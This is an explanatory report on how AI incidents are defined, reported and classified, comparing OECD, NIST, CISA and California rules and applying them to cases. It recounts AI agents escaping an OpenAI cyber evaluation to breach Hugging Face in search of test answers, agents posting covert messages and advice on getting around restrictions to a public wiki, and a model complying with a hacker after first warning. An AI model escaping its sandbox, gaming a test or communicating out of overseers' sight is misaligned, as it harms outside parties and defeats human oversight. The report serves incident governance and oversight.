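# How AI security incidents are defined, reported and classified

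## The bodies that receive incident reports and the terms they use

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying an authority, or the people affected, when an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. A report has to establish what happened, to whom, and who must be told, but none of these questions has a settled answer yet. Governments began to require such reports only recently, different agencies collect them under different laws, and some official documents define "incident" more broadly than others. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) include the usual reason for requiring reports, which is that authorities who hear promptly of a dangerous event can monitor it, assess it and respond. The company that runs a model may know of such an event weeks before anyone else.

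### Who can demand a report

Many reports start with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The law usually defines these companies by the amount of computation they use in training. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as the lawyers Gray and Noveroske explain, and a company above it with annual revenue over $500 million is a "large" frontier developer with further duties. Developers are well placed to report incidents because they hold the logs of what their models did and can switch a model off. They should also receive reports. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) that organisations training or testing AI agents give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

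The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025; both names shorten to AISI. In UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute describes its job as evaluating frontier models and finding risks before they reach the public. Developers trust it enough to let it test models with some of their protective filters off. That trust rests on agreement, however, and no British statute obliges a developer to tell AISI when something goes wrong. (The report just named concerns an incident of AISI's own, in which AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations.)

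AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 by re-establishing the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. It still has no power to demand reports. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's remit as voluntary agreements with developers, tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, guidelines, and coordination with other agencies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed voluntary testing agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.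 NIST and CAISI also have a role in adding AI to incident response standards, a task that *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) traces to the federal AI Action Plan.

A voluntary arrangement depends on what companies expect to happen to the information they share. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers deciding whether to share information with CAISI may now have to consider who else will receive it.

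ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia among the other countries with institutes, and describes the institutes' shared work as research, evaluation tools and compatible safety standards.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. In California, SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Members of the public can also file reports confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES collects the reports, but only the state's attorney general can penalize a developer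 for failing to send one, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

The federal government is developing another channel for incident reports. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces that instruction to a case in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process for companies only after it had issued the instruction.

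Most of these bodies therefore have either expertise in AI or the legal power to obtain reports, but not both. AISI and CAISI employ people who test frontier models and could probably understand a technical report quickly, but they rely on developers to report voluntarily. Developers have a legal duty to report to California's emergency agency, but AI models are a new subject for it. The EU AI Office comes closest to having both.

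### Incident, hazard, near miss and vulnerability

The events that reach these bodies depend on how incidents are defined. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published an influential set of definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which built on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. According to the OECD's article *Name it to tame it*, the definitions took over 18 months of deliberation and are meant to give regulators in different countries a common point of reference. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has since repeated the OECD's definition of an incident almost word for word.

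An AI incident, for Perset and Aranda, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. The harm must be of a listed kind:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
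- harm to property, communities or the environment

Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial loss or damaged reputation. "Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not. An incident can also occur before a product is released, since training a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright.

The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event or circumstance could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not done so. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards. They do not define vulnerability, a computer security term for a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry paper, describes vulnerabilities as flaws that may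 compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Its examples include data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data, though that is an attack rather than a weakness.

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to handle repeat prescriptions, and the agent will change a dose for anyone who claims to be a doctor. That weakness is a vulnerability. Once the agent is handling real prescriptions, there is also a hazard, because a patient could plausibly receive the wrong dose. If a relative poses as the doctor and has the dose doubled, but the pharmacist notices before handing over the tablets, that is a near miss. If nobody notices and the patient takes the tablets and falls ill, it is an incident. If the patient dies, it is a "serious AI incident" in the OECD's scheme. The OECD also has a graver class, the "AI disaster", for events that disrupt a whole community or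 society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Real cases are harder to classify. Perset and Aranda accept that a hazard can lie in a system's design, its training or the setting in which it operates, and can exist at any stage of the system's life. The pharmacy's agent might therefore count as a hazard while it is still being tested, and so would many vulnerabilities. A law that made every hazard reportable would cover weaknesses that nobody has ever exploited, quite possibly more than an agency could review. The definition depends mostly on the word "plausibly", which has no probability attached to it. The OECD also lets each jurisdiction judge what counts as serious and choose how much of the scheme to adopt. That flexibility probably helped governments agree on the text, but it reduces the uniformity the scheme was meant to create.

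Usage differs most over near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that covers both harm events and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. More recent US federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition does not require harm to an outsider. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If a pharmacy's AI agent doubled a dose on its own initiative, against its instructions, and the pharmacist caught the mistake, the event would be a near miss under the OECD's definitions but could well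 be a full incident under the US agencies' guidance.

In AISI's case, the institute declared a security incident, but its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, so the event would be a hazard under the OECD's definition. Neither label is wrong, but counts of "AI incidents" that use different definitions cannot be compared.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in May 2026 that people treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one activity when they are separate tools with different purposes. It compared the three on four points.

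| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all the parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containing the damage and putting it right |
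| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the pharmacy's case, the agent's developer would be sharing information if it warned other developers that agents of this type accept anyone's claim to be a doctor. It could do this before any patient was harmed. Reporting would mean formally notifying the authority named in a law, once the patient had fallen ill and if the event met that law's threshold. Response would mean switching the agent off, phoning every patient whose dose had changed and finding the fault. The developer might have to do all three in the same afternoon, with different people and lawyers for each.

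The practical argument for keeping the three separate is that each fails in a different way. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum warns that companies will withhold information if disclosing it in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. A report may be unreliable if it is due before engineers have had time to find the root cause. An authority can set up a channel for receiving reports and still have no one able to act on them, which applies to governments at least as much as to companies.

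The Forum represents developers, the companies that reporting laws bind, and its advice would keep mandatory reporting narrow. It wants precise definitions of a reportable event, written with input from those who will have to report. It would leave lower-risk events, including many near misses, to voluntary sharing. There is a fair case for this, since an agency that receives every anomaly may overlook the one that matters. Member companies signed a sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. As of May 2026 the exchange ran among those companies, so a near miss shared only there would reach a developer's competitors but no regulator. The Forum was still exploring how to include governments, and it told a NIST workshop that month that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

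Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and encouraging early and candid reports. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also covers near misses, but only as a voluntary practice.

Much of this discussion was about events that might happen. In the second half of 2026 developers, a hosting company and a government institute began to disclose events that had:

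- July 2026: an AI agent running an OpenAI cyber evaluation carried out an intrusion, of which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, later published a timeline, as the newsletter tl;dr sec reported.
- 28 July 2026: AISI detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation and went on to count 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, as UK AISI later disclosed.
- 9 October 2026: Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website, in Hoefer's account.
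- 9 October 2026: news also emerged that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, which the company detected in late September, as Hoefer recounts.

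## Telling a security incident from misuse and malfunction

AISI called its July event a security incident, although the AI agents it was testing caused the event and were not its target. This is a fairly new use of the phrase. In computer security, an incident is traditionally something that happens to a system, such as when somebody reads data without permission, alters a file or knocks a service offline. All of this can happen to an AI system, but a person can also use one to cause harm, or it can malfunction without an attacker. The distinction matters for the response because a security team can shut out an intruder but can do little about a model that gives bad medical advice.

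### What counts as a compromise

Security specialists define an incident as an event that damages, or could damage, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from the standards body ISO. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people or programs without permission to have it. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it.

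An attacker might target several parts of an AI system. The table gives examples for four of them: the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds), the training data, the prompts users type and the outputs they get back.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An outsider copies the model | An outsider alters the model so that a secret phrase changes its behaviour | An outsider deletes or locks the model file |
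| Training data | The model repeats private records it learned from | Somebody plants false or mislabelled examples | Somebody spoils so much data that the model is useless |
| Prompts | One customer reads another's conversations | A document contains hidden instructions that the user never wrote | Users lose access to their stored conversations |
| Outputs | A stranger reads the answers a company received | Somebody doctors an image so that the model misreads it | An attacker floods the service and nobody gets an answer |

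Integrity is the hardest of the three to judge. A technician can check ordinary software for tampering by comparing it with a clean copy. But a model's weights can match the clean copy exactly while an attacker controls its answer through the input, as with the doctored image. Models also give wrong answers when nobody has attacked them, so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence of an attack.

### NIST's two categories

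On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents because, as it wrote in the invitation, AI systems had become "both targets and sources of risk". At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed a category for each role. "AI under attack" covers events in which the AI system is the target, and "AI-induced incidents" covers those in which it is the source, through misuse or malfunction.

For AI under attack they adopted a working definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the US cybersecurity agency CISA works with companies. An incident is an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," one of the three security properties in any of the following:

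- the AI system itself
- "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system"
- "information stored on any of these systems"

The definition does not require harm. The word "imminently" extends it to an attack that staff stopped at the last moment, which the OECD would treat as a hazard. "Without lawful authority" excludes testers whom a company hires to attack its own model. It probably also excludes spontaneous failures, since the phrase implies that somebody acted without permission. "Enabled" is the vaguest term. A payment system that an AI agent operates presumably qualifies, and a laptop on which somebody uses a chatbot presumably does not, but many arrangements fall in between.

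An AI-induced incident is one in which "the development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm". This wording is close to the OECD's, but the OECD includes harm that an AI system leads to indirectly, while the NIST version has only "caused". Unlike the OECD, Raunak and Cihon would also let whoever applies the definition limit it to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Their examples of misuse include a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon, and a state that runs cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Under malfunction they list hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), reward hacking (a model earns a high score without doing the task properly), flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and failures in settings such as critical infrastructure.

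One of the two definitions is based on security properties and the other on harm, so some events fit neither. For example, if a chatbot invents a drug interaction and a nurse spots the mistake, nobody has attacked the chatbot or been harmed.

Attacks on AI and misuse can also overlap. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they list distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers) as misuse when a "threat actor" uses it to produce an uncensored model. Bieringer and colleagues describe much the same procedure as a way of stealing a model, so an official who received a report of it could defend either label.

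In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a talk at the same workshop, NIST computer scientist Nelson (2026) sorted events by the role AI plays in them. An event meets the definition that NIST shares with CISA if AI is the victim, but not if AI is the deceiver, for instance by writing a more convincing phishing email. Nelson also listed AI as a "force-multiplier", which could mean a system that carries out an attacker's campaign by itself or one that helps a defender detect intruders. He did not mark that role as inside or outside the definition. AI played that role in the attack on the Mexican government described below.

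### When misuse becomes a security matter

Sean McGregor, another speaker at the workshop, had spent eight years arguing over such labels. He helps run the AI Incident Database, a public collection that had reached 6,173 reports by then. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalled how the project chose its central word. "Accidents" left out intentional harm, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" did not describe events. The project chose "incidents" because it covered everything, which is probably why people now have to add an adjective to it.

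McGregor distinguishes security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, from misuse, which covers intentional harm, and accidents, which cover unintentional harm. This is NIST's scheme with the AI-induced category split into misuse and accidents. The split has a practical basis, because accident records are politically awkward to collect. Companies need them to improve their products, but they can also help a customer who sues. Security is technically harder, but commercially simpler because companies already work together on it.

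McGregor then blurs the line he drew between misuse and security incidents. He argues that misuse "maps to security in the presence of guardrails", the measures meant to stop a model from doing what its provider forbids. If a company hosts a model that is "not supposed to service this request" and the model does so anyway, he counts it as a security incident. On this view, a person who gets past a guardrail has taken something without permission, whatever they do with it afterwards.

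NIST's scheme leads to a different answer. The leading developers try to stop their models from helping anyone make a bioweapon, so a person who got such help would normally have bypassed a guardrail. Raunak and Cihon still classify the case as misuse.

McGregor's argument works well in some cases. Suppose the pharmacy in the earlier example had told its AI agent to change doses only for doctors. A relative who poses as the doctor and gets the dose doubled has bypassed a guardrail and corrupted a medical record, which is a loss of integrity by any definition. A security team is the right group to handle it.

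A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Taken literally, McGregor's rule makes every successful jailbreak of a hosted model a security incident, even when a teenager persuades a chatbot to tell a filthy joke that its provider has forbidden. It is hard to see which security property the joke compromises, since the weights are unchanged, nobody has read anyone else's data and the service is still running. If integrity means accuracy and completeness, even a jailbroken model that gives correct instructions for something dangerous has kept its integrity.

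Bieringer and colleagues treat tampering with an input to change a model's output as an attack on integrity, and Raunak and Cihon list "adversarial inputs" among the attacks on AI. Both descriptions could cover jailbreaks, but Raunak and Cihon's example is prompt injection, in which an attacker typically plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. The user is then a victim because the output no longer serves them, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model gets the output they wanted.

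The rule has other odd results. A provider that forbids very little would have very few security incidents, so a comparison of incident counts would favour the most permissive company. The rule also covers only hosted models. If a criminal downloads an openly available model and runs it at home, no host can refuse the request, so the same malware from the same prompt would count only as misuse. Unenforced bans cause another problem. If a provider's terms ban all medical advice and the model tells someone to rest a sprained ankle, the model was "not supposed to" answer, but the user has not bypassed any safeguard.

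Volume may be the most serious objection to McGregor's rule, and he raises it himself when he observes, in discussing misuse, that "we are approaching an infinity". More than a billion people use AI, and any of their prompts could be a jailbreak. The rule is probably best read as a way of deciding who should deal with a case. A jailbreak shows the provider that its safeguards have a weakness, and its security staff should record it. But reporting every jailbreak as an incident would make it hard to find the few that let somebody do real damage.

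### Four questions for sorting a report

NIST's definitions and McGregor's objection can be combined into a procedure of four questions. An event can receive more than one label.

1. Did anyone compromise the AI system? If somebody without authority endangered its confidentiality, integrity or availability, the event is an AI security incident in the narrow sense.
2. Did a person intend harm? If so, and the AI system was the means, the event is misuse. If nobody intended harm and nobody compromised the system, it is a malfunction.
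3. Did somebody breach a safeguard? This means a working barrier, as opposed to a line in the terms of use. If the answer is yes, there is a weakness to fix, and on McGregor's view misuse of a hosted model is also a security incident.
4. Did harm follow? If so, the event is an AI incident in the OECD's sense. If not, it may still be a hazard.

The table applies them to three standard examples and two real cases.

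| Case | Compromise? | Intent to harm? | Safeguard breached? | Harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Yes, of confidentiality | Yes, at least to the owner | Usually | Yes, to the owner's property | AI security incident |
| Poisoned training data | Yes, of integrity | Yes, if somebody planted the data | Only if the developer screened its data | Perhaps not yet | AI security incident, if anyone can prove it |
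| Wrong medical advice | No | No | No | Only if the patient acts on it | Malfunction |
| Mexican government agencies | Not of the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| Binance | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI security incident and misuse |

Model theft can be hard to classify because there are two ways to steal a model. A thief with access to the model file can copy it, which is a conventional break-in. A thief without access can query the model repeatedly and train an imitation on the answers. This may not breach any safeguard, because each query can look like an ordinary customer's. Bieringer and colleagues report that practitioners tend not to distinguish the two, since either way the company has lost its model. They warn that this can hide the cause. A company could easily respond by securing the model file when the thief had used queries.

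Data poisoning can be hard to prove. A model can behave badly because somebody planted false examples in its training data or because the developer collected poor ones, and the results can look alike. Finding a suspicious example in the data may not prove that it caused the behaviour. Without that proof, the first two questions have no firm answer, and the event could be either an attack or a malfunction. It is more honest to leave the type open in the report until the investigation is over.

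Wrong medical advice from a model may be a malfunction, or it may be a security incident caused by poisoned data or by hidden instructions in a web page the model read while looking for an answer. A patient who reports the advice can't tell which. The developer might find out from its logs, but not quickly. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Brennen, who works at IQT (In-Q-Tel), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends planning before any AI system is released what to do with it during those weeks.

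Malfunction used to be the safer guess when there was no evidence of an attacker. In 2021 IQT analysed 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. That figure is now a weak guide because it covers only incidents reported in the media, where a quiet theft of a model might never appear, and because it predates the chatbots that made misuse easy for anyone with an account.

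Brennen, writing for IQT, defines an AI incident as an event caused by an AI system's "undesirable or unexpected behavior" that leads to immediate or potential harm. A model may work normally while it is being stolen, so its theft does not clearly fit this definition, although IQT lists model extraction among its examples of intentional AI incidents.

### The attack on Mexican government agencies

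In late February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli company, revealed that someone had used commercial AI tools to break into Mexican government networks and steal tax and voter records. The hacker used Anthropic's model Claude to find weaknesses in the networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

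Accounts of the Mexican government data breach differ on its scale and the number of attackers. The first reports described about a month of activity from December 2025, and OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. According to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit delayed its fuller technical report until 10 April to give the victims time to respond. By then, the reported campaign covered nine agencies and ran until mid-February. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's figure of 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so this cannot be a count of living residents. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, while VPN Central attributes it to a single person. Both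 identify the tools as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The attacker compromised the agencies' systems, but the first question is about the AI system. None of these accounts describes anybody tampering with Claude or GPT-4.1, or reading other customers' data. Neither model "enabled" the Mexican networks in the sense of the CISA definition. A person intended harm and harm followed, so this was misuse and an AI incident. The OECD's entry likewise rests on the use of an AI system in a theft.

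NIST's scheme and McGregor's differ on the third question. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a news report in which Gambit's researchers describe Claude warning the user about malicious intent at first and complying later. Claude then executed thousands of commands on government networks. A safeguard existed and failed, so McGregor would call this a security incident at Anthropic as well as misuse. NIST lists its closest example, a state that runs cyber operations through accounts with an AI provider, as misuse.

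McGregor's version seems more useful here because it identifies something Anthropic had to do. The agencies could fix the holes in their own networks, but only Anthropic could ban the accounts, which it did after investigating Gambit's claims, and repair the safeguard. If the case is recorded only as a cyberattack on Mexico, the record has nowhere to include Anthropic's part of the response.

### The Binance theft

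The AI system in the Binance case belonged to the victim. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

Binance published an initial report on 3 November. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, give this sequence:

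- June: an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
- September: a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a company that did not exist and downloaded a coding test containing malware.
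- 20 October: the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- 29 October: with stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

By 3 November Binance had about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets frozen, and it has promised to cover its customers' losses.

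Whether anyone compromised the AI tool depends on what happened on 20 October, but neither account explains what the tool did. The hackers may have manipulated it into acting against Binance's interests, which would be a clear loss of integrity. They may instead have used it as an engineer would, from an engineer's computer, in which case it worked as designed but for the wrong person. The CISA definition probably covers this case too, since the hackers had no lawful authority and the tool helped them reach other systems, but that depends on how broadly one reads "enabled". The answers to the remaining questions are clear, and they make the theft a case of misuse as well. The AI tool was an object when the hackers took it over and a subject when they used it against the two developers. NIST's categories are easier to apply when an AI system plays only one of these roles.

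It is harder to decide how much of the theft to attribute to AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He said every other step was a classic technique and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a product for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has some interest in how people understand the case, but the published sequence of events supports his point. Since the OECD counts indirect harm, a database that follows its definition could reasonably record all $6.3 billion as a loss from an AI incident. Readers would be badly misled if they took that figure as a measure of the danger from AI, so a yes-or-no classification needs a note on which steps the AI system contributed to.

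### Whether AI needs its own rules

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues believe that AI security incidents need their own reporting system. They consider existing methods, from both cybersecurity and general AI reporting, "doomed to fail".

Researchers who examined a common reporting format from the OECD argue that general AI reporting fails for security incidents because it is about harm. The format's 29 fields record details such as who was harmed and how, but none covers the attacker or the weakness the attacker used. A reader of such a report learns what the victim suffered, but not how to prevent the next attack or whether publishing the details would mainly help other attackers.

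Their case against ordinary cybersecurity reporting is more interesting. That system grew up around the CVE database, a public catalogue of software flaws that dates from 1999. In the usual procedure, a researcher finds a flaw and tells the company privately, the company has an agreed time to fix it, and then the flaw becomes public. This works because most flaws are mistakes in a particular piece of code. Bieringer and colleagues think AI breaks the procedure at almost every stage:

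- The main weaknesses are already known and affect nearly every model, so a catalogue of them adds little. What defenders lack is knowledge of which ones attackers are actually using.
- A company may have no fix to apply, which removes the reason for the waiting period.
- An attack can succeed with a single query, so incidents could be far too numerous for a process in which engineers, lawyers and press officers discuss each one.
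- Outsiders often cannot verify a report, because the company keeps its model and data secret.
- The same error matters in one place and not in another. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a car and merely annoying at a supermarket checkout that has to recognise apples.

The paper suggests that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would save effort and give providers time to prepare. To get around secrecy, a company could find the root cause of an incident and demonstrate it on a different, public model. For example, if a certain string of text made a private model repeat its training data, other developers could learn this and test their own models without seeing the private one. An independent body would receive the reports, check the demonstrations and keep the reporter's identity hidden. The paper favours a body not run by a national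 government, and cites the CVE database, which nearly lost its US funding in April 2025.

This is a position paper, and its boldest claims are about what could happen. It acknowledges that conventional security incidents were still more common than attacks on AI. Most of its proposals (more fields on the form, disclosure in batches, and another way to prove a flaw) look like additions to the existing system, and only the independent body would be a new institution.

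The case against separate rules starts with Nelson, who asked the workshop which actual incidents would justify new guidance in SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to computer incidents. The guide, first published in 2004 and revised for the third time in 2025, serves incident response teams in every kind of organisation, including those that use no AI. Nelson noted that in some incidents only the attacker would be using AI. This appears to have been the case in the attack on the Mexican agencies. Their staff had to find the intruder, close the holes and work out what was missing, as they would have if the attacker had typed every command by hand.

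Most of the Binance case supports Nelson, since any good incident response guide already covers infected laptops and stolen passwords. The step on 20 October adds some work because investigators need to know what the AI tool could access, whose permissions it had, and whether its logs can distinguish the hackers' instructions from an engineer's. That would justify a short addition to the guide, but hardly a separate one.

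The argument is weaker for the companies that provide AI. A developer whose model has learned from poisoned data may have no clean version to restore and may have to retrain it. A guide written for break-ins is also of little use when a chatbot has encouraged somebody's delusions. NIST's plan after the workshop reflects this difference, with one workstream to update existing cybersecurity practice to cover attacks on AI and another to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Bieringer and colleagues would presumably object to the update, but it seems a sensible place to begin, given how much of the Binance theft was conventional.

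They make a stronger argument about AI agents, which can use other programs and make decisions with little supervision. They point out that an agent acting on its own can take a harmful action without anyone having given it a malicious input. The procedures for reporting attacks on AI mostly assume that somebody supplied such an input and that an investigator can look for it.

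## When an AI agent attacks an outside system on its own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. For Hugging Face this was an ordinary breach, in which an intruder read internal data and took credentials, and the security team had to get the intruder out. The event is harder to classify for OpenAI. It was not misuse, because no person meant to harm Hugging Face. Since nobody had tampered with OpenAI's models, it was an AI security incident only in the wide sense, which includes breaches that an AI system carries out. Of NIST's categories, that leaves malfunction, which also includes chatbots inventing facts.

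A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had filled a little-used German wiki with thousands of messages to one another. That event is even harder to classify because it did so little damage. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach two days after the alert that led it to the breach, but it did not publicly mention the wiki until outsiders had published the story.

### The Hugging Face breach

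OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, with its usual safeguards switched off to show what the models could really do. The company wanted the models to hack but, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company. The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to OpenAI about the case, says that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated with one another and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

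The technical report that OpenAI published in August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together give this sequence:

- Late May: a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
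- 5 July: after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server, and took it offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which it had detected "earlier this week", and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent system had done it, but not which model or whose.
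- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network started a new investigation.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected that activity to the breach and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI published its involvement.

Hugging Face therefore took at most four or five days to notice the intrusion, while OpenAI took eight. METR (2026), a nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to examine the agents' behaviour, found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert. Once OpenAI knew about the intrusion, it notified Hugging Face within about a day and the public a day later.

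The result looks worse when measured from an earlier date. OpenAI went public 24 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after its team had seen agents on the internet. It acknowledges in its report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. According to the report, agents also used Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July breach, but Hugging Face might reasonably have wanted to know about both incidents.

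On 6 July, a day after finding the damaged server, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. Software companies have reported vulnerabilities to each other for decades, so OpenAI's staff knew whom to tell and what to send. They had no comparable routine for reporting that an agent had found the flaw by itself and used it.

In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that during the incident its models had also got into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. On 5 September it was still notifying parties affected in smaller ways by its models. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but Casar complained in September that OpenAI's reply to Congress did not name any authorities.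 Mission Local reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

### The wiki case

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents that found it were apparently doing timed research tasks in which they could read the web but not post to it. They used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around restrictions.

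Published counts of the agents' posts differ. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) counts roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and roughly 18,000 when the other sites in the researchers' report are included, a distinction other accounts don't make. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote of nearly 20,000 posts on the German site, which looks like generous rounding. The 18,000 total is probably too low now, because Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that by 9 September the researchers had found credible traces of agents on 23 more sites.

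*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline based on the researchers' report. The agents first posted successfully on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed the messages on 2 June and began to clean up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and created backup copies when they found pages disappearing. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site, apparently by hand. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

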